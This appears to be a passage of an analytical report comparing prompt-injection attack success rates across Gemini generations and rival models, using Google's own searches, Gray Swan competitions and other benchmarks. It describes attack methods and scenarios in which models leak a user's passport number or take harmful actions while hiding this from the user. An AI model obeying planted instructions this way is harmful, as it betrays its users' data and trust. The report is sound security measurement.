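The gaps for Actor-Critic and TAP are under two points, too small to matter much. The gap for Beam Search is 7.6 points, more than sampling error would usually produce with 500 conversations in each test (about 5.6 points at 95% confidence). *Gemini 2.5* does not explain it. The researchers may have run the search again and found a weaker trigger, or used a different version of the model. If they ran a second search, the gap gives a rough idea of how much luck affects the search for a trigger, and differences of seven or eight points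 between models deserve some suspicion.

For 2.5 Flash, however, all three figures are identical in the two documents. Google probably carried them over from the white paper. If so, they describe a version of 2.5 Flash from May 2025 or earlier, although Google kept updating the model and its documentation afterwards.

### Different weak spots in 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro

TAP was the most successful attack against one trained model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the least successful against another, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against 2.5 Flash, TAP stole the passport number in 268 of the 500 conversations and Beam Search in 21. Against 2.5 Pro, TAP stole it in 154 and Beam Search in 319. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they exceed the discrepancy between the two sets of figures for 2.0 Flash.

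*Gemini 2.5* summarises this by calling Pro less resilient than Flash. Pro did have the higher maximum ASR (63.8% against 53.6%) and the higher average over the three methods (52.0% against 32.9%), but Flash did much worse than Pro against TAP, and the report does not comment on this reversal.

An attacker without access to probability scores, and so limited to TAP, would have done better against Flash than against Pro. But this doesn't show that Pro is safer from such attackers. TAP's 30.8% success rate against Pro understates its vulnerability to well-written messages, because Actor-Critic found a trigger in ordinary language that worked 61.4% of the time. TAP could in principle have found the same text but didn't. An attacker who obtained the trigger could send it to any number of people without needing the scores that helped to find it.

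The reason for the difference is unclear. Google trained both models to resist injections, but it has not disclosed whether they saw the same examples or how heavily it weighted them in each. Unlike Pro, Flash and the smaller 2.5 models were trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities for the next token. This could have changed the effect of the security training. The search may also explain part of the difference, since Beam Search may have stalled early on Flash but not on Pro.

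Google published no figures for 2.0 Pro, which it released only as an experimental model, so the improvement from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro spans two generations. The published data don't show how much of that improvement came before adversarial fine-tuning, though they partly show this for Flash.

### Gemini 3 Pro, a claim without a rate

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) called it "our most secure model yet" and listed "increased resistance to prompt injections" among its improvements. The launch post doesn't give an attack success rate, name a test or describe how Google achieved the increase. It also doesn't name the model used for comparison, presumably 2.5 Pro, or distinguish indirect injections from hostile text that users type themselves.

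VentureBeat, a technology news site, attributed both phrases to the Gemini 3 model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's uses, limits and test results. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) never mentions prompt injection. It lists two main risks, jailbreaks and a possible loss of quality in long conversations, and says that jailbreak resistance had improved since 2.5 Pro but was "still an open research problem". Jailbreaks are a different attack, so that statement does not show how well the model resists prompt injection.

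The card's safety table covers harmful content, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals. Every entry is a change from 2.5 Pro, such as −10.4% for violations in text responses, without the baseline rate. Readers therefore can't recover the original figures as they can for the 1.5 models, for which the technical report gave both the rate and the difference. Google DeepMind also warned that it had improved its evaluations, so the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The table has no row for injections, and one in this format would have shown the direction of change but not how often an attack worked.

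Google's separate assessment of severe risks does not cover prompt injection either, as VentureBeat noted in another article. It tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The model card lists automated attacks for "safety and security considerations" among Google's evaluations, so Google may well have run an injection test internally. The launch post mentions outside assessments by several organisations, but it gives no results for injections either.

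According to its model card, Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. Whatever 2.5 Pro had learned from adversarial examples was stored in its own parameters, so Google would have had to train Gemini 3 Pro against attacks again, with the old examples or new ones. The card lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the model's safety measures, but these are general methods, and the card does not connect them with prompt injection.

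Google probably repeated the training. In June 2025, it named adversarial training and "model hardening" among its standing defences for generative AI, and it later wrote that it trains the model behind Gemini in Chrome on known attacks. In April 2026, Google said of its Workspace products that it was "continuously improving" the resistance of its language models to indirect injection. These are statements of general policy, and Google did not say in them which versions received which training or how well it worked.

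Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date" in May 2025 and published evidence in the white paper at the same time. The white paper showed that TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. The equivalent claim for Gemini 3 could be as well founded, or better, but nobody outside Google can check it against such a figure.

### The later Gemini 3 models

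Google released new versions quickly in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists, among others, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, 3.5 Flash in May, 3.6 Flash in July, 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash in September. Google does not appear to have published an attack success rate from its three-search test for any of them.

Some of these models build on earlier ones, which makes it harder to say what training each one had. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes a model based on 3.5 Flash and refers readers to the 3.5 card for details of training data and hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 card, so anyone who wants to know how Google processed the data for 3.7 Flash has to go back through the 3.6 card to the 3.5 card.

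If "based on" means that Google continued training the earlier model, 3.7 Flash may have inherited resistance to injections from 3.5 Flash, whereas Gemini 3 Pro could not have inherited it from 2.5 Pro this way. 3.7 Flash could also have lost some resistance, because further training on other tasks can weaken what a model learned before. Only a new test of each version would show whether this had happened. If Google had published a low ASR for 3.5 Flash, that figure would be only a reasonable guess for 3.7 Flash.

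### Gemini 4 Argon and the launch table

With Gemini 4, Google returned to publishing a comparative result. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence. Google made the model generally available on 13 October, with a launch post also by Kavukcuoglu. The results table from the launch reportedly ranks Argon first for resistance to hijacking by planted instructions. Future AGI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, identified the benchmark as IPI (indirect prompt injection), from the AI security company Gray Swan.

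Google's own 2025 test measured how much a model had improved since the previous generation, whereas the launch table compares Argon with its competitors. An outside benchmark has advantages, since Google did not design the attacks and other companies' models face the same ones. But first place could mean that attacks almost never work on Argon, or that they work fairly often but even more often on the other models. It also doesn't show whether Argon is more resistant than Gemini 3 Pro, or whether adversarial fine-tuning is the reason.

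A developer may run an outside benchmark itself. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), a machine-written audit of the launch claims, counted 19 rows in the table. Google had produced Argon's score itself in ten of them. Argon was first outright in 13 rows, tied for first in one and behind in five, so Google did include some tests that its model lost. The table is an image, and the text of the post does not name the rival models.

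Google also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) with the model. Its "Adversarial Robustness" chapter takes up about four of more than 90 pages. The chapter's headings cover jailbreaks, with one subsection on cybersecurity and another on chemical and biological harm. This focus makes sense in a document about severe misuse, but it differs from that of the 2025 white paper, which is about indirect prompt injection.

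### Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon

Google followed Argon with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon within weeks. As of 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included neither. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon are dated the day each model was released, so Google can publish cards promptly. Carbon may have lacked one because it was open only to selected users at first.

Without a card, there is no standard place to check whether Google trained Carbon or Neon against injections, or how it tested them. Argon's position in the launch table does not answer these questions, even if the three models are closely related, because models of the same generation can differ widely. The two trained 2.5 models had Beam Search ASRs of 4.2% and 63.8%. The most direct claim about Carbon comes from the security company PromptArmor, which advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark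 with successful attacks on Carbon.

### Why the figures do not form one series

The results were above 95% for Gemini 1.5 and 54% to 64% for Gemini 2.5. Plotting them with Argon's score from October 2026 would probably show a steep decline, but most of that decline could come from the change of test.

Google's ASR counts only the best trigger, whereas many benchmarks average over a large number of attacks, including weak ones. Suppose an attacker has 100 triggers, of which one works in 60% of conversations and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is 0.6%, while Google's 2025 method gives an ASR of 60%.

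The number of attempts makes a similar difference. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes two figures on an IPI benchmark for Claude Opus 5, a model from Google's competitor Anthropic. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

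$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.2% and *k* = 15, this gives about 3%. The measured rate was lower, probably because the attempts were not independent, since an attack tends to fail in scenarios where the previous one failed. Even so, the measured rate was ten times as high with 15 attempts as with one. A score for Argon is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and even with it, the score would not be comparable with one from a search that revised its triggers over many rounds.

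Comparisons within the table of six models are sound, as long as they stay with one search method or with the highest ASR and allow for some luck in the searches. The white paper's results for 2.0 and 2.5 Flash can also be compared with each other. Beyond that, the record breaks off:

- Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro cannot be compared from Google's statements, except that Google says resistance increased. It gave no figure for the newer model.
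- Gemini 3 Pro and Argon cannot be compared either, because the older model has no published rate from Google to set beside a newer one.
- Argon's benchmark result cannot be compared with the 2025 ASRs for Gemini 2.5. The attacks, the scenarios and the way of counting successes are all different.
- For Carbon and Neon, there is no result from Google to compare with anything.

To make a new figure from its own test comparable with the earlier ones, Google would need to run the same attack search on an old model as well and publish both rates. Google wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was continuing to develop its adversarial evaluations, so the attacks have presumably become stronger since 2025. If a stronger search reached 50% against Gemini 4, that could be a considerable improvement on the 53.6% that an older search reached against 2.5 Flash.

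## What outside tests found about the later models

Google has published attack success rates (ASRs) from its own search methods only for models up to Gemini 2.5, so most of the evidence on later models comes from outside the company. Much of it comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions in which people attack AI models, turns the successful attacks into benchmarks, and supplies AI developers with an automated attacker. Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors, published several of the Gemini results alongside its own models' scores, which were usually better.

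### The 92% figure for Gemini 3 Pro

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack rates "as high as 92 percent" for models like Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The 92% belongs to Gemini 3 Pro alone, and it is the rate after 100 attempts. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", copied out the numbers from Anthropic's announcement chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025):

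| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 resisted a single attack attempt equally well, but Gemini did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 with more attempts. The attack success rate against Gemini was 60.7% after ten attempts, below the 74% expected if the attempts were independent, so Gemini must have been much harder to attack in some scenarios than in others.

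The rates come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, thousands of people attacked AI models in an online arena, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models. The attackers' goals included getting models to leak confidential data and make unauthorised payments. Replaying these attacks is a static test because nobody revised them for Gemini 3 Pro.

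The card has two charts, one for indirect injections and one that adds jailbreaks and "direct" injections, in which the attacker talks to the model. The announcement chart is probably the second, because its title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks" and its three best models are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in the order that Anthropic gave for the combined test. Anthropic also wrote that adding the direct attacks raised attackers' success rates for every model, so Gemini 3 Pro's rate for indirect injection alone was probably below 92%.

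A later figure may be more accurate. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had dropped its direct-injection metric by February 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of the card for the next-generation Claude Mythos Preview, gives attack success rates of up to 75.6% after 100 attempts for Gemini models, the most vulnerable of the 14 models tested. But it doesn't identify the Gemini model with the highest rate, and it gives two different single-attempt rates for Mythos Preview, so the figure is only a rough guide.

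### Gemini 2.5 Pro in a public competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan held a three-week competition on indirect injection, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts worked.

Google's rivals had a large part in the competition. Anthropic proposed it, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, but nobody from Google did. The UK AI Security Institute was a sponsor. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which made it hard to single out one company's model. Google DeepMind has since become a partner, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also lists further rounds up to August 2026.

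The 41 scenarios covered assistants with tools for areas such as shopping or healthcare, agents that edit code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and wrote the text for one place in the retrieved content. They could see the response and try again as often as they liked, so these were adaptive attacks by people. An attack usually counted only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off any extra filters, so the results are for the models alone.

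Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

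Much of the gap came from computer use, where attacks on Gemini worked 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% for tool use. Gemini would still have come last without computer use, but by a smaller margin.

The 8.5% also leaves out many attacks that Google would count in its test. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the conditions for hiding the attack. Google counts a leak whether or not the user could notice it, so the 16% is closer to what Google measures. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the corresponding figure was between 1% and 3%.

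Gemini ran with its reasoning mode on, while most of the other models ran without theirs. This probably didn't put Gemini at a disadvantage, since Kimi K2, the one model Gray Swan later tested both ways, resisted slightly more attacks with reasoning than without.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation contributed to the method of analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stressed how sharply the models differed but gave no rate for Gemini or any other model.

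### Replaying the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro too late for the competition. Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran each one once against the original 13 models, Gemini 3 Pro and one other model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Rates for the other models ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These rates are higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

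The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the collection included attacks that people had written against it and none written against Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model from each scenario, so at most 369 of the 2,679 were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked on it again, about 36% of the remaining attacks would also have worked, compared with at most 19% for Gemini 3 Pro.

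Even at these limits, the attacks worked only about half as often on Gemini 3 Pro as on its predecessor. This doesn't show how well it would have resisted people who could adapt their attacks to it. Gemini 2.5 had also done much better against Google's own static attacks than against TAP, which is adaptive.

### The later Gemini 3 models

Gray Swan keeps turning attacks from its competitions into new versions of its indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark, and Anthropic has published the scores in its system cards. In July 2026, according to figures quoted by Schneier on Security, the best non-Anthropic model was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Any Gemini model in that comparison must have had a rate at least that high.

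By September, a Gemini model had the best score outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 24% to 53% for most other companies' models. The rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The test used 1,804 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use, again replayed without adaptation.

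Gray Swan changed the benchmark between July and September, so these numbers don't show that Gemini improved. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July and 4.8% on the new version.

Anthropic also noted two features of the September test that affect comparisons between companies. It left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because models do worse on attacks that people developed against them. It also understood that Gray Swan had tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% could be the result for the model alone or with some protection from Google. The Claude models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, but with general filters that sometimes passed a request to an older Claude model.

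Gray Swan gives participating companies the attacks that worked on their own models. This is useful for security, but a company that trains on those attacks may do better on similar attacks in the next benchmark than on unfamiliar ones.

A different test was less favourable to Gemini. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with an ASR of 29.6% in May 2026, the highest of five models. GLM-5 was at 27.8%, GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2%, Kimi K2.5 at 16.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 10.7%. The top three are close enough that their order may mean little, and the listing doesn't include the number of attempts or whether the attacks were adaptive.

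### FrontierBreach and Gemini 4

The main outside results for Gemini 4 come from FrontierBreach, a benchmark published by PromptArmor, which sells security services to companies that use AI. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to show that every model is vulnerable, but no obvious reason to favour Google, whose models ranked first and second.

The tasks are long professional assignments from the GDPval benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor adds attacks modelled on ones it has found in real products, with goals such as stealing data or installing ransomware. Every model seems to have faced the same attacks, which would make those attacks static. The leaderboard ranks models working as agents, not finished products such as the Gemini app.

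| Model | ASR | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The order of the top models depends on a small number of successful attacks. The leaderboard's percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model, which would mean 5 successful attacks on Carbon, 9 on Argon and 16 on GPT-6 Astra. Carbon's lead over Argon and Argon's lead over Astra could each easily be due to chance. The leaderboard is marked "k=5", which could mean that PromptArmor averaged five runs or that it counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. The second method would be a much harder test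 for the model.

PromptArmor claims to have the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Carbon. This is less impressive because few outsiders can have tested a model that was at first open only to selected users. PromptArmor also seems to have added Carbon late, since the 34.9% average it gives for its "original 21 models" is exactly the average of the 21 models other than Carbon. If PromptArmor prepared its attacks before it could try them on Carbon, a search aimed at Carbon might well find more that work.

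Comparing generations of Gemini is more useful. In both FrontierBreach and the September IPI test, a late Gemini 3 Flash model had about twice the ASR of Claude Opus 5 (22.4% against 10.0%, and 9.2% against 4.8%). The tests used different Flash models, but their results for Google relative to Anthropic before Gemini 4 were fairly similar. Argon's ASR in FrontierBreach was less than half of Opus 5's. This suggests a real improvement with Gemini 4, though some of the difference could come from comparing Argon with a smaller Flash model.

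### Why the rates cannot be set side by side

Google's test, the ART benchmark and the public competition all produce an "attack success rate", but each rate measures something different. Suppose a tester tries the same 100 triggers on two hypothetical models. On model A, one trigger works in 50% of conversations, and each of the other 99 works in a random 5%. On model B, every trigger works only in the same 10% of conversations.

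| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with a random trigger | 5.5% | 10% |
| At least one success when all 100 are tried | 99.7% | 10% |
| Best single trigger | 50% | 10% |

For model A, the single-attempt rate is the average over the triggers, (50% + 99 × 5%) / 100. The rate for 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 99.7\%$$

because a conversation is safe only if the strong trigger and all 99 weak ones fail. The same model, facing the same triggers, gets 5.5%, 99.7% or 50% depending on what the tester counts. The choice also changes which model looks safer, since A does better after one attempt and far worse on the other two measures.

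Google's figures are of the third kind, so comparing them with Gemini 3 Pro's results doesn't show whether the risk rose or fell. The highest figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Gemini 2.5* was 63.8%. Gemini 3 Pro's 12.5% after one attempt is about 80% lower, while its 92.0% after 100 attempts is about 44% higher.

The three measures suit different attackers. The single-attempt rate for collected attacks fits an attacker who copies a known trigger and sends it once. The rate after 100 attempts fits one who can keep sending new messages to the same person without being noticed. The best-trigger rate fits one who practises in private, picks the strongest trigger and sends it to many people.

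The simulated attacker in Google's test also could not see the conversation, while participants in the competition could tailor their text to it, which made each attempt easier. But the competition's 8.5% average includes thousands of failed experiments, which lower it, and Google's method discards such failures.

### How Google's claims hold up

The outside results support Google's claim that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injections than earlier models. They also partly support Argon's first place in Google's launch table, because PromptArmor put Argon ahead of the main OpenAI and Anthropic models on tasks different from those in the table. The launch table reportedly used the IPI benchmark. If it used the September version with 15 attempts and included Fable 5.1, Argon would have needed an attack success rate below 1.0%, about a ninth of Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate, to come first outright.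 That would be a very large improvement in a few weeks, so it matters which version of the benchmark and which rival models Google used.

None of the results contradicts a figure that Google published. Google called both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 its most secure models so far, but this compared them only with its own earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of 13 models to attack in the competition, and Gemini 3 Pro came last of the five in Anthropic's chart after 10 and 100 attempts. A company choosing between suppliers would have got the wrong impression from Google's statements alone.

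The outside tests can't show whether adversarial fine-tuning caused the improvement, because outsiders have access only to the models Google releases and can't compare the same model with and without the training. The tests also can't confirm or refute Google's finding that 2.5 Pro was less resilient than 2.5 Flash, because the competition included only Pro.

The largest gap is in adaptive testing. The Gray Swan results for Gemini 3 all come from replayed attacks, and the FrontierBreach results for Gemini 4 probably do too. Anthropic's tests on its own models show how much adaptive attacks can matter. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.8% of IPI scenarios, but when Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on a set of coding scenarios and tested it on the same ones, 90.9% of its attempts succeeded. Anthropic regards that attacker as much stronger than a realistic one,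 and Anthropic's filters sent some of the requests to an older model, though attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic published no equivalent result for Gemini.

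## Does greater capability bring robustness?

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that more capable models "aren't necessarily more secure", and that models with better instruction-following are in some cases easier to attack. Google's researchers had run their attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Over that time, the models' general ability improved dramatically, but their resistance to injection did not improve as much. The researchers warned against counting on better models to solve the problem by recognizing suspicious requests, such as an email that asks for the user's passport number.

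The Gemini researchers expected that, in the short term, greater capability would not improve robustness "without intentional reasoning". Developers can build in this reasoning during training, or the model can do it while responding. The researchers cited early evidence that greater capability combined with such reasoning can help.

As worded, Google's claim is that greater capability is not enough on its own to make a model resist attacks, and that in some cases it helps the attacker. Google did not claim that capability never helps a model resist. Which of the two effects applies matters to anyone planning a defence. If capability is merely not enough, a better model is still a good starting point for security training. If it helps the attacker, every upgrade makes an assistant without that training more dangerous, and the training has to improve just to keep the risk from rising.

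### Why a better model can be easier to attack

The passport attack needs competent work from the model it targets, which has to find the number from a description, copy it exactly and write a valid function call. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a product of two probabilities:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{obeys}) \times P(\text{completes the theft} \mid \text{obeys})$$

Suppose an older model obeys a trigger in 90% of conversations but gets the call right in only 60% of those, for an ASR of 54%. A newer model obeys in 70% and gets it right 98% of the time, for an ASR of 69%. The newer model is less gullible and still loses more secrets. (These numbers are invented.)

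In one case, Gemini emailed the attacker the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the secret. Nothing leaked, but only because the model followed the attacker's instructions incorrectly. This is why Google's researchers warned against mistaking a lack of ability for security.

Their results for different secrets point the same way, though less clearly. Averaged over the three searches, both tools and both text formats, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash was 88% for passport numbers and 56% for password reset tokens. Google attributes this difference to the tokens being much longer, at 65 characters on average. But the rate for social security numbers, which are about as short as passport numbers, averaged only 70%, so length can't be the only factor.

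*Silent Egress* (2026) extends the argument to other abilities. A model that uses tools more reliably is more likely to make the call an attacker wants, a longer context leaves more room for planted text, and better reasoning makes multi-step attacks easier to carry out. On this view, a model that followed instructions perfectly would execute every injected one. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the paper's tests covered only a small Qwen model.

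A model that perfectly followed its user's instructions would ignore commands that an attacker had planted in an email. Better instruction-following helps the attacker only if it means the model is more willing to act on any command in the text it reads, and whether that is true of a new model depends on what its developer trained it to do.

A strong model can still readily follow planted instructions. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated these instructions as necessary steps in its task and carried them out along with the rest. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so many users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

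Low capability doesn't protect a model well, however. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, completed only 17.5% of the *INFUSE* tasks without an attack, yet attacks on it succeeded 29.9% of the time. A harmful command can be much easier to carry out than the user's task.

### Gemini's own record

Google published figures for three generations of Gemini, and in each one the most successful attack worked better on the larger model than on the smaller one. When each attack search is considered separately, the larger model did worse in seven of nine comparisons, although two of those seven gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

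Comparisons between generations are less consistent. TAP's success rate rose from 82.2% on 1.5 Flash to 98.4% on 2.0 Flash, which is Google's best example of a better model being easier to attack. But the other two searches became less successful between the same two models. If greater capability had been the main influence, one would expect at least Actor-Critic to have improved too, since it also writes ordinary language.

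Google's researchers again cited capability to explain why TAP remained so effective against Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote that the increase in ability since 2.0 "likely contributed" to the smaller improvement against attacks in natural language. Consistent with this, TAP found its best calendar trigger for 2.5 Flash with 2,160 queries, half as many as for 2.0 Flash.

Google's explanation can fairly be called "likely", but it remains a guess. No published experiment isolates the effect, since Google has not compared the same model with and without the injection training. A simpler explanation is that a model can easily learn to ignore requests that end in nonsense, while persuasive stories vary endlessly. TAP also worked less well on 2.5 Pro than on 2.5 Flash, the opposite of what one would expect if elaborate stories worked best on the most capable models.

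### Larger and smaller open models

Open models allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can test several sizes from one family and know that nobody has added a defence. Chen and colleagues compared three Llama models of increasing ability in their work on Meta-SecAlign. Before any defensive training, the strongest had the highest ASR on every benchmark. The difference between two Qwen models was larger. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 26.7% against Qwen3.6-27B, which also completed about twice as many ordinary tasks. The two Qwen models come from different generations, so size is not the only difference between them.

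The pattern also appears when models rank documents and one document contains text meant to move it to the top. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger models were usually easier to manipulate. Vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size in Google's open Gemma 3 models but erratically in Qwen 3, whose smallest version had an ASR of 99.9% in one setting, higher than that of any larger version.

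*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) studied a defence called JATMO, which makes models less likely to follow any instructions. Among models with this defence, those that wrote better text were more susceptible to prompt injection.

Other results don't fit this pattern. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen 2.5 on 480 prompts. Among the sizes that handled clean prompts well, the ASR rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, a model which the researchers had compressed to fit their hardware. Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on clean prompts, but its ASR was only 27.1%. In *INFUSE*, the larger Llama and Gemma models were safer, but the smallest Qwen model was the safest in its family.

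Google was right that greater capability can help the attacker. It does in many model families that haven't been adversarially trained, but not always. Llama and Qwen models of similar ability can differ more in robustness than two sizes of the same model do, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters at least as much as how capable it is.

### Correlations across many models

Three larger studies examined whether capability and robustness were related in models from different companies. The earliest was a Gray Swan competition in March and April 2025, co-sponsored by Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there was little consistency among individual models. GPT-4.5 was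 about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similar in ability but differed substantially in robustness.

That study mixed indirect injections with attacks typed into the chat, and the indirect ones succeeded more often (27.1% against 5.7%). Its overall pattern may therefore not hold for indirect injection alone.

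Dziemian and colleagues tested only indirect injection in their later competition. They compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 across 13 models. A correlation of −1 would mean that ASR fell in a straight line as the test score rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. *INFUSE*, which plotted 16 models, found a correlation of −0.28 using MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning.

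The two correlations are close, and both suggest that greater capability helps, but neither is strong evidence. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation between models. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong protective effect, no effect, or a slightly harmful one. For *INFUSE*, the interval is about −0.68 to +0.25.

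Training is also a confounding factor, because the companies with the most capable models tend to be the ones that can afford extensive training against injections. That alone would produce a negative correlation between capability and attack success, even if capability had no effect on robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw ability.

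Confounding should be weaker when the models compared come from the same company. In the same competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more attacks than Sonnet 4.5, which resisted more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic gave all three similar security training, this is the opposite of what happened with the Llama models, which had no such training. This suggests that capability may help once a model has been trained to recognize which instructions to follow. Gemini 2.5 doesn't fit this pattern, since Pro had the higher maximum ASR even though both models had Google's training.

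### When capability helps the defender

The same skill that lets a model follow a trigger lets it follow a warning about triggers. Google's researchers saw this in early tests on Gemini 1.5, where they tested in-context learning, the defence that explains prompt injection and gives examples before the retrieved content. The two models started at almost the same level, and the results were very different:

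| Attack | 1.5 Flash, no defence | 1.5 Flash, with examples | 1.5 Pro, no defence | 1.5 Pro, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 97.6% | 89.0% | 98.2% | 14.6% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 74.2% | 99.4% | 8.8% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 62.0% | 87.8% | 8.8% |

The examples barely helped Flash against Actor-Critic but stopped most attacks on Pro. Google attributes the difference to the more capable model making better use of the examples. This result suggests that greater capability helps at least sometimes.

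But Google had prepared these triggers against undefended models, so the attacks were static. When the researchers later let TAP adapt to the same kind of defence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAP's ASR rose from 67.6% to 98.4%. They published no adaptive test of the defence on 1.5 Pro, so it is unknown whether the ASR there would have stayed as low as 8.8% against adaptive attacks.

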